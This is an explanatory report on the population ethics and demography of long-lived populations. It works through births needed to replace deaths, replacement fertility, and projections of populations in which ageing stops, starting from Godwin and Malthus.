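# Population ethics of a stationary or shrinking population of long-lived people

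## The question and the terms needed to answer it

Population ethics is the part of moral philosophy that compares outcomes in which different people, or different numbers of people, exist. Its stock examples are mostly about growth, such as whether it would be good to have another child, or whether a crowded world could be better than a roomier one with happier people. The same problems arise for a population that doesn't grow and in which hardly anyone dies, because births must then be rare too.

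In a village of 800 people where the average life lasts 80 years, ten villagers die in a typical year, and ten births keep the population at 800. If the average life lasted 1,000 years, four births every five years would keep it at 800, and most of the children who would have grown up there under the old death rates would never exist.

Is that a loss, and to whom? The villagers themselves gain centuries of life. The missing children are harder to count as losers, because they never exist to be deprived of anything. Some philosophers still hold that a world with more good lives is better. The villagers may also lose something. New people bring new ideas and eventually take over jobs from people who hold old ones, so a village with few newcomers might stagnate. The size of these losses depends first on arithmetic about births and ages, then on evidence about innovation, and only after that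 on moral theory.

### Godwin's conjecture and Malthus's reply

The question predates population ethics as a field. In 1761 Robert Wallace proposed common property as a cure for the worst evils of society, but then despaired of the proposal because he thought people living so happily would multiply until there were far too many of them. The English philosopher William Godwin took up this objection in *Of Property*, the last book of *Political Justice* (1793). Godwin mainly replied that overcrowding was very far off, since three quarters of the habitable globe was still uncultivated, and that it made no sense to refuse a great good for fear of such a distant problem.

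Godwin then offered an argument that he openly called speculation. He said the mind already has some power over the body, as when good news drives off an illness. That power might grow without limit, until cheerfulness, clear thinking and benevolence could keep a person alive indefinitely, though people would first have to abolish sleep. The same cultivation of the mind would make them indifferent to sex, so that the people alive when the earth is full "will cease to propagate". Godwin added that they might also be immortal by then, which would leave the earth to "a people of men, and not of children", with no new generation having to learn the truth afresh every thirty years.

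In Godwin's argument, people stop having children because desire fades, not because they have stopped dying. Immortality is a separate conjecture, and the argument does not imply that the two changes would happen at the same time.

In *An Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798), which he said grew out of a conversation with a friend about Godwin, Thomas Malthus objected that the earth would be "more encumbered than ever" unless sexual desire declined faster than lives lengthened. He added that desire had shown no sign of dying out in all of history, and that there were no more signs of people becoming immortal than of their growing four eyes and four hands.

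Malthus looks right so far that desire would not fade, but contraception has separated desire from births, which both writers tied together. The worldwide average was 2.3 births per woman in 2024, down from 3.3 in 1990, according to United Nations figures reported by NDTV. A future with few births therefore doesn't require desire to fade. Births must still fall about as far as deaths do, and that part of the objection stands.

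Malthus also made a moral objection, which is closer to the present question. He called Godwin's kind of immortality "narrow, partial, and unjust" because countless generations would live and die before a few beings, no more than the earth can hold at one time, got to live for ever. His objection concerns people who lived too early to become immortal, and leaves out those who are never born because earlier people still fill the earth.

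### Counting lives and births

Life expectancy is the average number of years newborns would live if a given year's death rates applied to them at every age. For Japanese women, who have the longest in the world, it was 87.33 years in 2025, according to the health ministry figures in News On Japan's *Japan Life Expectancy Rises for Both Men and Women* (2026). Death rates will probably change during the lives of girls born that year, so the figure describes conditions in 2025 better than it predicts how long they will live.

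A stationary population has constant death rates and equal numbers of births and deaths every year, so its size and mix of ages stay the same. The village of 800 is stationary both with ten births a year and with four births every five years.

The total fertility rate is the number of children a woman would have over her life if, at each age, she had children at that age's birth rate in a given year. The 2.3 births per woman for 2024 is the sum of that year's birth rates for women of each age. Today a total fertility rate of about 2.1 makes each generation as large as the one before, and demographers call this level replacement fertility. It differs from the replacement birth rate, which is the number of births per 1,000 people per year at which births equal deaths.

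### Death without ageing

If ageing ended, people would still die from accidents, homicide and the diseases that strike the young. An adult's risk of dying within the year now climbs steeply with age, but without ageing it would stay roughly flat. The simplest way to model this is with a constant risk of 0.1% a year, or one death per 1,000 people, which is about the current risk for Americans in their mid-twenties.

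If the risk of death is constant, life expectancy is one divided by that risk. At a risk of 0.001 a year, a newborn's chance of being alive is 1 at the start of the first year, 0.999 at the start of the second, 0.999 × 0.999 at the start of the third, and so on. Life expectancy is the sum of these chances, 1 ÷ (1 − 0.999), or 1,000 years. (Counting only completed years gives 999.) A reader at the economics site Econlib (2009) gave the exact rule, that life expectancy is the reciprocal of the "force of mortality", the risk of death at each moment.

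If people live 1,000 years on average and their risk of death is the same at every age, most die before 1,000. Half die by about 693, about 37% reach 1,000, and about 5% live past 3,000. A person of 900 faces the same risk as a newborn, so both can expect to live another 1,000 years.

Published guesses differ partly because some give the average lifespan and others give the time it takes for half the population to die. Alex Comfort, who wrote on the biology of ageing, estimated in 1964 that if people stayed as vigorous as they are at 12, half of them would die within about 700 years. Cryonics Archive's *Misadventure as a Cause of Death in a Long-Lived Population* quotes the estimate but fails to reproduce it, though a yearly risk of death of 0.1% gives almost exactly that figure. The American death rate at ages 10 to 14 was much lower in 1981, at 29.6 per 100,000, and at that rate half the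 population would still be alive after 2,300 years.

Children are a poor guide, though, because they don't drive or work on building sites. University of Illinois Physics Van's *Mortality Stats* (2011) started instead from the American accident rate, about 60 deaths per 100,000 people a year, which gives a typical life of around 1,600 years if nothing else killed anyone. Homicide adds roughly 10 per 100,000, which lowers this to about 1,400 years. A typical life of 1,000 years corresponds to a total annual risk of 0.1%, or 100 per 100,000, which leaves 30 for whatever disease remains. On these numbers, 1,000 years is a reasonable round figure.

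The constant annual death rate of 0.1% is an assumption. People who expect to live another thousand years might take more care on the roads, and wars and epidemics concentrate deaths in particular years, which a constant rate leaves out.

Life expectancy is nowhere near 1,000 years. *Evidence on Slowing Progress in Longevity* (Patricio and Baudisch, 2026) found no evidence that the average yearly gain in record female life expectancy, about 0.18 years, has changed since 1836. At that pace, Japanese life expectancy would take roughly 5,000 more years to reach 1,000. *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains* (Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas, 2025), however, forecasts slower gains for people born between 1939 and 2000. *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity* (Bonnet, Alliger and colleagues, 2026) found that gains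 across 450 western European regions shrank after 2005 but held nearly steady in the regions where people live longest.

That dispute is about months of life gained per decade. A life expectancy of 1,000 years would require a medicine that stops ageing itself.

### Three stipulated populations

This report uses one example throughout, with three populations simple enough for the calculations to be done by hand. Each population starts at 10 billion people, close to the peak of around 10.3 billion that the United Nations (2024) expects the world's population to reach in the mid-2080s. Everything else about them is stipulated, and none of the three is a forecast.

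| Population | Life expectancy | Births each year | Size over time | Average lifetime welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-lived | 80 years | Equal to deaths | Constant | 80 |
| Long-lived | 1,000 years | Equal to deaths | Constant | 1,000 |
| Shrinking | 1,000 years | Half of deaths | Falls every year | 1,000 |

The short-lived population is a simplified version of the present world, in which most people die old. The other two populations differ from each other only in births. In both, nobody ages, and everyone has the same 0.1% risk of dying each year from birth.

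The last column depends on lifetime welfare, which is how well a whole life goes for the person who lives it. It is measured on a numerical scale where zero is a life that is neither good nor bad for that person. In all three populations, each year of life adds one unit, so someone who dies at 80 has a lifetime welfare of 80, and someone in the long-lived population who dies in an accident at 30 has a lifetime welfare of 30.

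One unit a year is a strong assumption, because it makes the nine-hundredth year of a life as good as the ninth. Godwin worried that novelty wears off, that the old grow cold and indifferent, and that after a certain round "life delights no more". His remedy was virtue, whose charm supposedly never fades. The assumption also rules out any effect of a population's size or age on how well its members live, including any effect through slower innovation. But it allows a clean comparison. In any given year the short-lived and the long-lived population contain the same number of people, living equally well. They differ only in whether those years make up many short lives or few long ones.

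### Theories that rank populations

To decide whether many short lives are better than few long ones, we need a population axiology, a theory that ranks outcomes that differ in who exists, how many exist and how well they live. The introductory article *Population Ethics* compares a world of 100 people with a welfare of 10 each to a world of 200 people with a welfare of 5 each. An axiology that ranks worlds by total welfare ranks these two as equal, since both totals are 1,000, while one that ranks them by average welfare ranks the first higher.

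Economists and philosophers disagreed about this choice long before population ethics had a name. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion*, the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick complained that political economists of Malthus's school seemed to want the population with the highest average happiness, whereas he thought utilitarians should want the one with the greatest total happiness.

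The main families are these, with N for the number of people and Q for their average lifetime welfare:

- The total view: an outcome is better the larger the sum of welfare in it, N × Q.
- The average view: an outcome is better the higher Q is, whatever N is.
- Variable-value views: extra people add value, but less and less of it as the population grows, so that Q counts in full and N with diminishing weight.
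- The critical-level view: a life adds value only by the amount by which its welfare exceeds a fixed positive level c, which makes the total N × (Q − c). (A variant replaces the single level with a range.)
- Person-affecting views: people who exist whichever option is chosen get more weight than people who exist only on one option, or all the weight.

We can apply the total, average, variable-value and critical-level views if we know how many lives an outcome contains and how good each one is. To apply a person-affecting view, we also need a date, because the group of people who exist whatever happens is different before a change in death rates than five centuries after it.

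## Calculating how many births replace deaths when few people die

The size of a stationary population depends on how many people are born each year and how long they live on average. To see why, count the population by age. If there are B births every year, the people aged 50 are the survivors of the B people born fifty years ago, so their number is B times the chance of living to 50. The same goes for every other age. Adding up all the ages gives B times the sum of the chances of being alive at each age, and that sum is life expectancy, e. With K for the size of the population,

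K = B × e.

The village of 800 fits this equation with either 10 births a year and a life expectancy of 80, or 0.8 births a year and a life expectancy of 1,000. Rearranging gives B = K ÷ e, the number of births a year that will hold a population at size K. A population of 10 billion needs 125 million births a year at a life expectancy of 80, 10 million at 1,000, and 1 million at 10,000.

The equation holds only for stationary populations, and the world's population isn't stationary. According to INED's *All countries*, a table compiled by the French demographic institute from United Nations projections, 8.3 billion people are alive in 2026, with 16.0 births and 7.7 deaths per 1,000 people a year and a life expectancy of 73.8 years. A stationary population with that life expectancy would have 13.6 births and the same number of deaths per 1,000. The actual death rate is much lower because decades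 of growth have left the world with far more young people than old ones.

K = Be can still give the size at which the world's population would eventually settle if yearly births and death rates both stayed as they are. At 16.0 births per 1,000 people, about 133 million people are born each year. Multiplying that by a life expectancy of 73.8 years gives 9.8 billion.

China had 7.92 million births in 2025, or 5.63 per 1,000 people, the lowest rate since the founding of the People's Republic (Ford 2026, *China*). At a life expectancy of about 79, that many births a year can sustain about 626 million people, less than half of China's 1.4 billion. If Chinese people lived 1,000 years on average, the same number of births would sustain 7.9 billion people, nearly as many as the world has now.

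### Two things called the replacement rate

Because K = Be, the replacement birth rate is 1,000 ÷ e births per 1,000 people, which falls towards zero as lives lengthen. When newspapers mention "the replacement rate", they nearly always mean replacement fertility, which is measured in children per woman and hardly depends on life expectancy.

For a generation to replace itself, each newborn girl must on average go on to have one daughter. About 105 boys are born for every 100 girls, so a woman needs 2.05 children to have one daughter on average. She needs slightly more to make up for the girls who die before they can become mothers:

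replacement fertility = 2.05 ÷ (a girl's chance of surviving to childbearing age).

If 98% of girls survive that long, the result is 2.09, which rounds to the familiar 2.1. *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* (Aris, 2026) reports that the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick put the figure for the whole world nearer 2.20, because more children die in poor countries.

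Survival after childbearing doesn't appear in the formula. A woman who has two children at 30 adds the same number of people to the next generation whether she dies at 60 or at 6,000. This is a well-known general result in biology. *The Effect of Post-Reproductive Lifespan on the Fixation Probability of Beneficial Mutations* states that two populations with the same survival and births up to the last age of reproduction must grow at the same rate, however long their members live afterwards. The two populations can still differ enormously in size.

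The table gives both quantities for 10 billion people. The calculations use an average age at childbirth of 30 and, for the two longest life expectancies, a risk of death that is the same at every age.

| Life expectancy | Births a year that replace deaths | Replacement birth rate (per 1,000 people) | Replacement fertility (children per woman) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 years | 125 million | 12.5 | About 2.1 |
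| 1,000 years | 10 million | 1 | 2.11 |
| 10,000 years | 1 million | 0.1 | 2.06 |
| Nobody dies | 0 | 0 | 2.05 |

One birth per 1,000 people a year equals two children per woman when people live 1,000 years on average. Half of the 1,000 people are women, so the rate is about 2 births per 1,000 women a year, which adds up to two children over an average life.

*Replacement fertility, what has it been and what does it mean?* (2005), an article from Britain's statistics office, warned that the term is "more complex than is often assumed". Most of the trouble comes from treating 2.1 children per woman as the level that keeps a population's size constant. The Center for Retirement Research at Boston College describes it as the level "under which the total population remains stable", and United Nations findings reported by NDTV describe it similarly. That is true in the long run if death rates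 don't change. But if life expectancy rises from 80 to 1,000 and women keep having 2.1 children at the usual ages, yearly births stay the same and the population ends up 12.5 times as large.

For a few decades, even a much smaller gain in survival can affect population size more than a rise in fertility. *Investments in health and mortality reduction to address population decline* compares population projections for 2050. The United Nations projects that Bulgaria, where women have 1.59 children each, will have 5.45 million people. It would have 5.88 million if fertility had immediately risen to replacement, and 6.29 million if Bulgarians instead had Japanese death rates. In at least 28 countries and territories, longer lives would offset more of the decline than replacement fertility would. But at 1.59 children per woman, each Bulgarian generation would still be about a quarter smaller than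 the last, so the decline would resume once survival stopped improving.

The opposite mistake is to conclude from the tiny replacement birth rate that a long-lived population needs hardly any children per woman. If women had a twelfth as many children over their lives as they do now, each generation would be about a twelfth the size of the one before. The population would stay large for a very long time, because so few people would die each year, but it would eventually dwindle almost to nothing.

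A population can keep growing for decades after its fertility falls below 2.1. Weil (2024) notes in *Replacement Fertility is Neither Natural nor Optimal nor Likely* that Japan's fertility fell below replacement in 1974, but deaths didn't exceed births until 2005. Longer lives would lengthen that lag. Suppose that life expectancy in the short-lived population rose to 1,000 years while fertility fell so far that each generation was a quarter smaller than the last. Births would start at about 94 million a year and deaths at 10 million, and births would exceed deaths for around two centuries.

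### How later parenthood changes the final size

Replacement fertility sets the size of each generation relative to the last, but not the number of years between them. Joshua Goldstein and Wilhelm Schlag worked out how the time between generations affects population size in *Longer Life and Population Growth* (1999).

Let m be the mean age at childbearing, which is roughly the length of a generation. A stationary population has B × m births in that time. Now suppose that women go on replacing themselves exactly but have their children later, at a mean age of m'. The same number of births then stretches over m' years instead of m, so yearly births settle at B × (m/m'). If life expectancy changes from e to e' as well, K = Be gives the new size:

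K' = K × (e'/e) × (m/m').

The population's final size is proportional to the average lifespan and inversely proportional to the mean age at childbearing. *Long-Term Population Decline in Europe* (Goldstein, Lutz and Scherbov, 2003) gives a modest example, in which a rise in the mean age at childbearing from 29 to 33 lowers long-run births by 1 − 29/33, or about 12%.

In the running example, if life expectancy rises from 80 to 1,000 years and mothers still give birth at 30 on average, the formula implies that the population would grow from 10 billion toward 125 billion over several thousand years. For it to stay at 10 billion, the mean age at childbearing would also have to rise by a factor of 12.5, to 375.

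The figure of 375 is easier to understand if we imagine people queuing to have children, oldest first. Just before death rates fall, about 3.75 billion people in the short-lived population are under 30 (125 million births a year for 30 years) and have not yet had children. At replacement fertility, they will have 3.75 billion children between them. A constant population allows only 10 million births a year, so these births take 375 years. A girl born just before the change would be about 375 when her turn came, and the people born during those centuries would have their children over the next 375 years.

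Replacement fertility would also no longer be constant if women waited this long to have children. At a 0.1% annual risk of death, about 31% of people would die before age 375, so women who reached that age would need about three children each to make up for those who didn't.

Goldstein and Schlag offered some evidence that childbearing moves later as lives lengthen, including a comparison of 25 mammal species in which the longer-lived ones tend to have their young later. Europeans have also been having children later. Goldstein and colleagues took the mean age at childbearing in the European Union as 29 in 2000, rising by about 0.2 years every year. At a life expectancy of 80 and a mean age at childbearing of 30, each extra year of life requires a delay of only about four and a half months to keep the population level. Estimates of the yearly rise in record life expectancy range from the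 0.18 years mentioned earlier to the three months that Weil cites, so Europeans were postponing children two to three times as fast as the formula requires.

I wouldn't put much weight on either comparison, though.

Species breed at different ages because they evolved under different death rates, so these differences are weak evidence of what people would do if their own death rates suddenly fell. Europeans have also had many reasons to postpone children besides longer lives, such as contraception, longer education and women's careers. When European families first shrank, the mean age at childbearing fell while life expectancy rose, because fewer women were having a sixth or seventh child around 40.

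Biology sets a tighter limit on delaying births, because the mean age at childbearing could hardly go beyond 45 if treatments stopped ageing in every organ except the ovaries. Even at 45, the formula gives a final population of 83 billion. To keep the population level by delaying births, people would need to extend fertility as well as lifespan.

The formula also assumes that women who wait still have enough children to replace themselves, and today they often don't. Goldstein and colleagues cite a study of identical twins which found that each year of delay lowers the number of children a woman eventually has by about 3%. They start from a western European population in which each generation is 90% as large as the last. Four years of delay would lower that to 80% and nearly double the yearly rate of decline, from 0.36% to 0.68%. The 3% reduction per year can't continue for centuries, since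 it would leave practically no children, and some of it presumably reflects the decline in fertility with age, which an ageless population would avoid. Still, the finding is a reason to doubt that people could postpone children for 345 years and then have as many as they would have had at 30.

Weil has a more basic objection to assuming replacement. World population grew by only about 1% per generation between the birth of Christ and 1500, so fertility must have been extremely close to replacement. Malthus's mechanism kept it there, because population growth made people poorer, and poverty raised deaths and lowered births until growth stopped. That mechanism no longer operates in rich countries, and Weil sees nothing else that would keep fertility at replacement. American women born in 1960 had 2.0 children on average, but only 35% had exactly two, so an average near two doesn't show that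 two is a natural number of children. Goldstein and Schlag's formula is therefore best read as conditional on replacement fertility, which there is no particular reason to expect in a long-lived population.

### If nobody died

With no deaths at all, life expectancy is infinite and K = Be no longer gives a final size. Any births make the population grow, but how it grows depends on the number of children per woman. (From here on, boys and girls are equally common, so that replacement fertility is exactly two.)

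If no one dies and women have two children each, every generation is as large as the last. The population then grows without limit, but by the same number of people each year rather than the same percentage, which is far slower than exponential growth. If deaths ceased in the short-lived population and births stayed at 125 million a year, it would have 22.5 billion people after a century and 135 billion after a thousand years. Its growth rate would fall from 1.25% a year at the start to 0.56% after a century and 0.09% after a thousand years.

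More's *Overcoming Population Arguments to Living Longer* quotes S. Jay Olshansky, who studies ageing and longevity, as saying in 2002 that if we achieved immortality today, the population would grow more slowly than it did in the baby boom after the Second World War. When nobody dies, the growth rate equals the birth rate, which for the world in 2026 is 1.6% a year. World population grew by about 2% a year in the late 1960s. The comparison is fair for the first years after such a change, but the baby boom ended, and people who never died would remain in the population.

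Below two children per woman, the population approaches a limit even though nobody dies. Let N be the number of people in a founding generation that has yet to have children, and let q be the size of each generation as a fraction of the one before, so that q is half the number of children per woman. The founders have qN children, who have q²N children in turn, and the total is

N + qN + q²N + q³N + ... = N ÷ (1 − q).

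At 1.5 children per woman, q is 0.75 and the population never exceeds four times N. At 1.99 children, q is 0.995 and the limit is 200 times N. At 0.72, South Korea's fertility rate in 2023, the limit is less than 1.6 times N. In *An Interview With Leonid Gavrilov And Natalia Gavrilova* (2018), the two biodemographers describe the same result: below two children per woman, explosive growth is impossible and the population levels off towards an upper limit.

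N has to leave out people who have already had their children, or the limit comes out much too high. Of the 10 billion people in the short-lived population, 6.25 billion are over 30 and, if everyone has children at 30, will have no more. The 3.75 billion younger people are the founding generation, and at 1.5 children per woman they and their descendants number at most 15 billion. Adding the 6.25 billion older people, who stay alive, gives a limit of 21.25 billion for the whole population. Including them in N would give 40 billion.

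If no one dies, having children later delays the population's approach to its limit but doesn't change the limit. At 1.99 children per woman, the population takes about 138 generations to get halfway there, which is over 4,000 years if people become parents at 30 and over 50,000 if they become parents at 375. When people do die, having children later lowers the final population size, because more of the earlier generations have died by the time later ones are born.

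An average below two children per woman doesn't guarantee a finite limit on population, however, because fertility must stay below two in every lasting group. Suppose nine tenths of women have 1.5 children, one tenth have three, and daughters have as many children as their mothers did. The average is 1.65, but the high-fertility group grows by half every generation and eventually makes up nearly everyone. INED puts fertility in 2026 at 1.41 children per woman in Europe, 1.87 in Asia and 3.89 in Africa. African fertility is falling, but Weil sees no reason for all countries, or all groups within a country, to settle at the same level.

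### How far births would have to fall from today's level

Suppose the risk of death fell to 0.1% a year for everyone alive in 2026. Deaths among the world's 8.3 billion people would drop at once to 8.3 million a year. The population's fairly young age structure would not affect this number, because the risk is the same at every age. To keep the population constant, births would have to fall by about 94%, from 133 million a year to 8.3 million.

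The present decline in births is much smaller than the one this would require. China's record low of 5.63 births per 1,000 people is more than five times the rate required at a life expectancy of 1,000 years. Geruso and Spears (2023) describe a low-fertility future in which the world has only 20 million births a year by 2350, which they note would be the fewest since the ninth century. A world of 8.3 billion people with a life expectancy of 1,000 years would immediately need fewer than half that many births a year to keep its population from growing.

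If births fell by the same proportion at every age, the total fertility rate would fall from 2.23 to about 0.14, a fifth of South Korea's rate in 2023. Women could still end up with more than 0.14 children each, because the total fertility rate is lower while women are postponing births. In the European Union figures that Goldstein and colleagues used, the rate was 1.5 but would have been 1.8 without postponement. Women who stayed fertile for centuries could have hardly any children in the decades after the change and still have two in the end.

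If menopause still came at around 50, women couldn't make up the missing births later, so most young women alive when death rates fell would have to stay childless for good. Fifty years later, every woman of childbearing age would have been born after that fall, when only about 4 million girls were born each year. To keep births at 8.3 million a year, these women would need about 2.1 children each, fifteen times as many as their mothers' generation had.

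## Projecting the population when death rates fall

The formulas for births and population size give the size at which a population settles, but not how large it gets on the way there. To find the path, demographers use the cohort-component method, which moves each age group forward in time and adds the babies:

1. Multiply the number of people in each age group by their chance of surviving into the next one.
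2. Multiply the number of women in each age group by the birth rate at that age, and add up the births. The babies who survive to the end of the period become the new youngest group.
3. Start again from the new population.

Professional projections use age groups of one or five years, but 20-year groups are enough to do the running example by hand. Suppose everyone in the short-lived population dies at exactly 80, so each of its four age groups has 2.5 billion people. The risk of death then falls to 0.1% a year for everyone, and women have an average of 1.5 children, all born when the mother is between 20 and 39.

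At that risk, 98% of people survive each 20-year step. If women had two children each, births in a step would equal the average number of people aged 20 to 39. At 1.5 children, births are three quarters of that, or about 1.86 billion in the first step, and 1.84 billion of these babies are still alive at the end of it. In billions, the first two steps look like this:

| Age | Start | After 20 years | After 40 years |
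|---|---|---|---|
| 0–19 | 2.50 | 1.84 | 1.58 |
| 20–39 | 2.50 | 2.45 | 1.80 |
| 40–59 | 2.50 | 2.45 | 2.40 |
| 60–79 | 2.50 | 2.45 | 2.40 |
| 80 and over | 0 | 2.45 | 4.80 |
| Total | 10.00 | 11.64 | 12.99 |

Births fall from the start, but the population grows because people who would have died at 80 are still alive. After a century it is 15.3 billion. If everyone had kept dying at 80, it would have been 5.0 billion with the same 1.5 children per woman.

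### Sweden over a century

The biodemographers Leonid Gavrilov and Natalia Gavrilova made the best-known projection of this kind in *Demographic Consequences of Defeating Aging* (2010). They started from the 9 million people living in Sweden in 2005 and projected the population to 2105. They chose Sweden, they said in *An Interview With Leonid Gavrilov And Natalia Gavrilova*, because its demographic data are so detailed and accurate. More, who advocates longer lives, reports these results:

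| Assumption about ageing | Change in population by 2105 |
|---|---|
| Ageing continues as now | Falls by a third |
| Ageing stops at 60 for 10% of people | −28% |
| The same, but another 1% of people join each year and the last 5% refuse | −13.5% |
| Ageing stops at 60 for everyone | +22% |
| After 60, the risk of death falls to that of a ten-year-old | +22% |
| The same, but from 40 | +47% |

People still die in this projection after ageing stops at 60. The median lifespan rises from 84 to 134 years for men and from 88 to 180 for women, which implies that the yearly risk of death past 60 is a little under 1% for men and a little over 0.5% for women. That is five to nine times the risk in the running example. The fifth scenario gives the same 22% as the fourth, although lower death rates should leave more people alive, so one of the two figures may be a mistake.

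Stopping ageing at 60 hardly affects births, because the extra survivors are past menopause. Treating a tenth of the population therefore has about a tenth of the effect of treating everyone, 5 or 6 percentage points rather than 55.

Gavrilov and Gavrilova concluded that "population changes are surprisingly slow in their response to a dramatic life extension", a line More quotes. That is fair if the comparison is with Sweden's population in 2005. But a population of 11 million is over 80% larger than the 6 million Sweden would otherwise have in 2105.

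### The world to 2100

The two biodemographers never ran the projection for the whole world. In the interview they said it would need a special study, and the result would be a set of scenarios for future fertility. Hughes, Kuhn and colleagues (2015) published such a set in *Opportunities and challenges of a world with negligible senescence*. "Negligible senescence" means ageing has become too slow to detect. They used International Futures, a forecasting system that links population to health, the economy and the environment.

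In their scenario, treatments spread evenly across the world over 20 years from 2020 and nearly eliminate death from disease. According to *A World Without Aging*, an episode of a web series about life extension, they also assumed that deaths from accidents would fall sharply, that mental illness would still cause some deaths, and that women could have children at any age. Their results for 2100 depend heavily on fertility:

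| Scenario | Children per woman in 2100 | Population in 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ageing continues | 1.9 | 10.1 billion |
| Negligible senescence, low fertility | 1.0 | 11.6 billion |
| Negligible senescence, medium fertility | 1.9 | 14.8 billion |
| Negligible senescence, high fertility | 3.0 | Nearly 20 billion |

The first and third rows have the same fertility, so the difference of 4.7 billion people is the effect of lower mortality. The difference between low and high fertility is larger, at about 8 billion. Fight Aging!'s *A Demographic Model of a World with Negligible Senescence* quotes Hughes and colleagues' reasons for this wide range. Women who stay fertile for longer might have more children, while governments and the public might want fewer births to slow growth. Pomerleau (2015), in *what happens when we defeat aging*, gives two more of Hughes and colleagues' reasons for the low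 figure. People who don't expect to die may feel less need to replace themselves, and they won't need children to look after them in old age.

The longevity campaigner Aubrey de Grey, whose foundation paid for the study, wrote that population growth with rejuvenation "only rather modestly exceeds" growth without it. Pomerleau doubted that "modestly" was the right word, and it does seem too weak for a population 47% larger and still growing in 2100.

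The projection of 14.8 billion also depends on nearly everyone getting the treatment. Hughes and colleagues assumed a price of $5,000 for each added year of healthy life, which they thought rich countries could afford. They found that poor countries would struggle to pay even with price cuts of up to 95%. At $10,000, widespread treatment would at first be infeasible even in the richest countries. If only some countries could pay, world population would rise by less, much as Sweden's projected population rises by less when only a tenth of people are treated.

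Hunger might also stop deaths from disease from staying near zero. In the medium-fertility scenario, 10% of people are undernourished in 2100, compared with 4% if ageing continues.

### Why the projections seem to disagree

Davis and Davoudpour (2023) give a more alarming answer in *Life Extension and Overpopulation*. They revised a formula from Davis's earlier book, *New Methuselahs*, to include deaths from causes other than ageing. They found no significant population growth at a life expectancy of 120 and the fertility of today's developed countries. At a life expectancy of 1,000, however, severe overpopulation can follow even when fertility is very low. Davis's book had already proposed limiting reproduction for people who use life extension.

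So Sweden grows by a fifth without ageing, the world grows by about half more than it otherwise would, and Davis and Davoudpour warn of severe overpopulation. Most of the disagreement disappears once the running example has the same range of assumptions. In every row below, the population starts at 10 billion and women have their children between 20 and 39. (At life expectancies of 80 and 120, everyone dies at exactly that age.)

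| Life expectancy | Children per woman | After a century | Largest size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 years | 1.5 | 5.0 billion | 10 billion, at the start |
| 120 years | 1.5 | 9.4 billion | 13.5 billion, after 40 years |
| 1,000 years | 1.0 | 12.1 billion | 12.1 billion, after about 80 years |
| 1,000 years | 1.5 | 15.3 billion | 16.0 billion, after about 180 years |
| 1,000 years | 1.9 | 19.1 billion | 31 billion, after about 500 years |

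The second row fits what Davis found for a life expectancy of 120. The population bulges while nobody reaches the new age of death, and then its decline resumes. In *The ethics, economics, and demographics of delaying aging*, Kuruc and Manley reach a similar conclusion about 20 extra years of healthy life. They expect world population to peak this century and then fall persistently, and think lower death rates would only slow the fall.

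The time horizon matters most when fertility is just below replacement. At 1.5 children per woman, nearly all the growth happens in the first century, so a 100-year projection misses little of it. At 1.9, the same projection misses more than half of the growth, because each generation is only slightly smaller than the last and many more are still to come.

Fertility differs too. *Investments in health and mortality reduction to address population decline* gives a Swedish figure of 1.67 children per woman for 2021. Hughes and colleagues started from a world average of about 2.5, which falls to 1.9 over most of the century in their medium scenario. The world's population is also younger than Sweden's, so a larger share of its women have yet to have children.

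The age at which women have children determines how many generations fit into the projection. About three generations fit into a century if women give birth at 30, but only two if they give birth at 50. Davis and Davoudpour's formula also includes the spacing of births, so it can show which combinations of fertility and spacing would avoid severe overpopulation.

If the remaining risk of death is 0.7% a year, roughly what the Swedish projection implies past 60, half of a group dies within a century, compared with only a tenth at 0.1%. For the first few generations, though, removing these deaths as well as those from ageing makes less difference to the size of the population. *A World Without Aging* gives rough estimates of a little over 17 billion people if deaths from ageing had stopped overnight in 2020, and a little under 19 billion if all deaths had.

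On these numbers, the warning about a life expectancy of 1,000 is right for fertility close to two, which would eventually triple the population. It is harder to accept for very low fertility, because with one child per woman the population in the running example never grows by more than about a fifth. The word "severe" would then fit only if the world were already nearly full.

### Fewer deaths or more births by 2050

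The same arithmetic is good news for countries that are losing people. *Investments in health and mortality reduction to address population decline*, by Stuart Gietel-Basten and colleagues, found that Bulgaria would have more people in 2050 with Japanese death rates than with replacement fertility. The comparison used the cohort-component method and assumed no migration, with Japanese death rates applying from 2022.

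They looked most closely at 13 countries in the World Health Organization's European Region whose populations will shrink by at least 5%. Together these countries had 267.3 million people in 2022:

| Projection for the 13 countries | Population in 2050 | Loss since 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected fertility and mortality | 233.5 million | 33.8 million |
| Replacement fertility at once | 253.2 million | 14.1 million |
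| Japanese death rates at once | 265.6 million | 1.7 million |

In Russia and Moldova, the population would still fall with replacement fertility but would grow with Japanese death rates.

Countries such as Latvia, where male life expectancy was 69.4 years in 2022 against a European Union average of 77.9, have an unusual amount to gain from lower death rates. Adopting Japanese death rates would have little effect on population size where people already live long. South Korea, for example, would have 45.8 million people in 2050 instead of 45.0 million, while replacement fertility would give it 52.8 million. Replacement fertility would add more people than Japanese death rates in most of the 80 countries and territories that the researchers list.

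The short horizon also favours lower mortality. A life saved in 2022 counts in full by 2050, but a girl born in 2022 is only 28 by then and may not have had children yet. Over a century, her children and grandchildren would count too.

Japan and South Korea might still be able to hold off decline through longer lives, but they would need death rates well below any that exist today. The Swedish projection assumes such rates, and under them the population grows by a fifth instead of shrinking by a third.

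### What is known about future fertility

Every projection above depends on how many children women will have, and forecasters have no well-tested theory of that. According to Weil, fertility fell below replacement in Britain in 1973, in South Korea in 1985, in China in 1992 and in Brazil in 2005. Many demographers at first thought low fertility was a temporary effect of modernisation. In 2009, Myrskylä, Kohler and Billari found signs in data from 2005 that fertility recovers in the most developed countries. When Weil repeated the comparison with data from 2019, fertility seemed to stop falling at high levels of development, but it didn't rise.

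Government efforts haven't done much either. Japan has tried repeatedly to raise births since 1989, when news that fertility had dropped to 1.57 children per woman shocked the country, but thirty years later fertility had fallen to 1.36.

Some forecasters nevertheless assume that fertility will partly recover. More summarises projections in which the Wittgenstein Centre, an Austrian research institute, assumed that fertility in low-fertility countries will converge on 1.75 children per woman by 2200. That figure came from expert opinion. South Korea's fertility would have to more than double to reach it.

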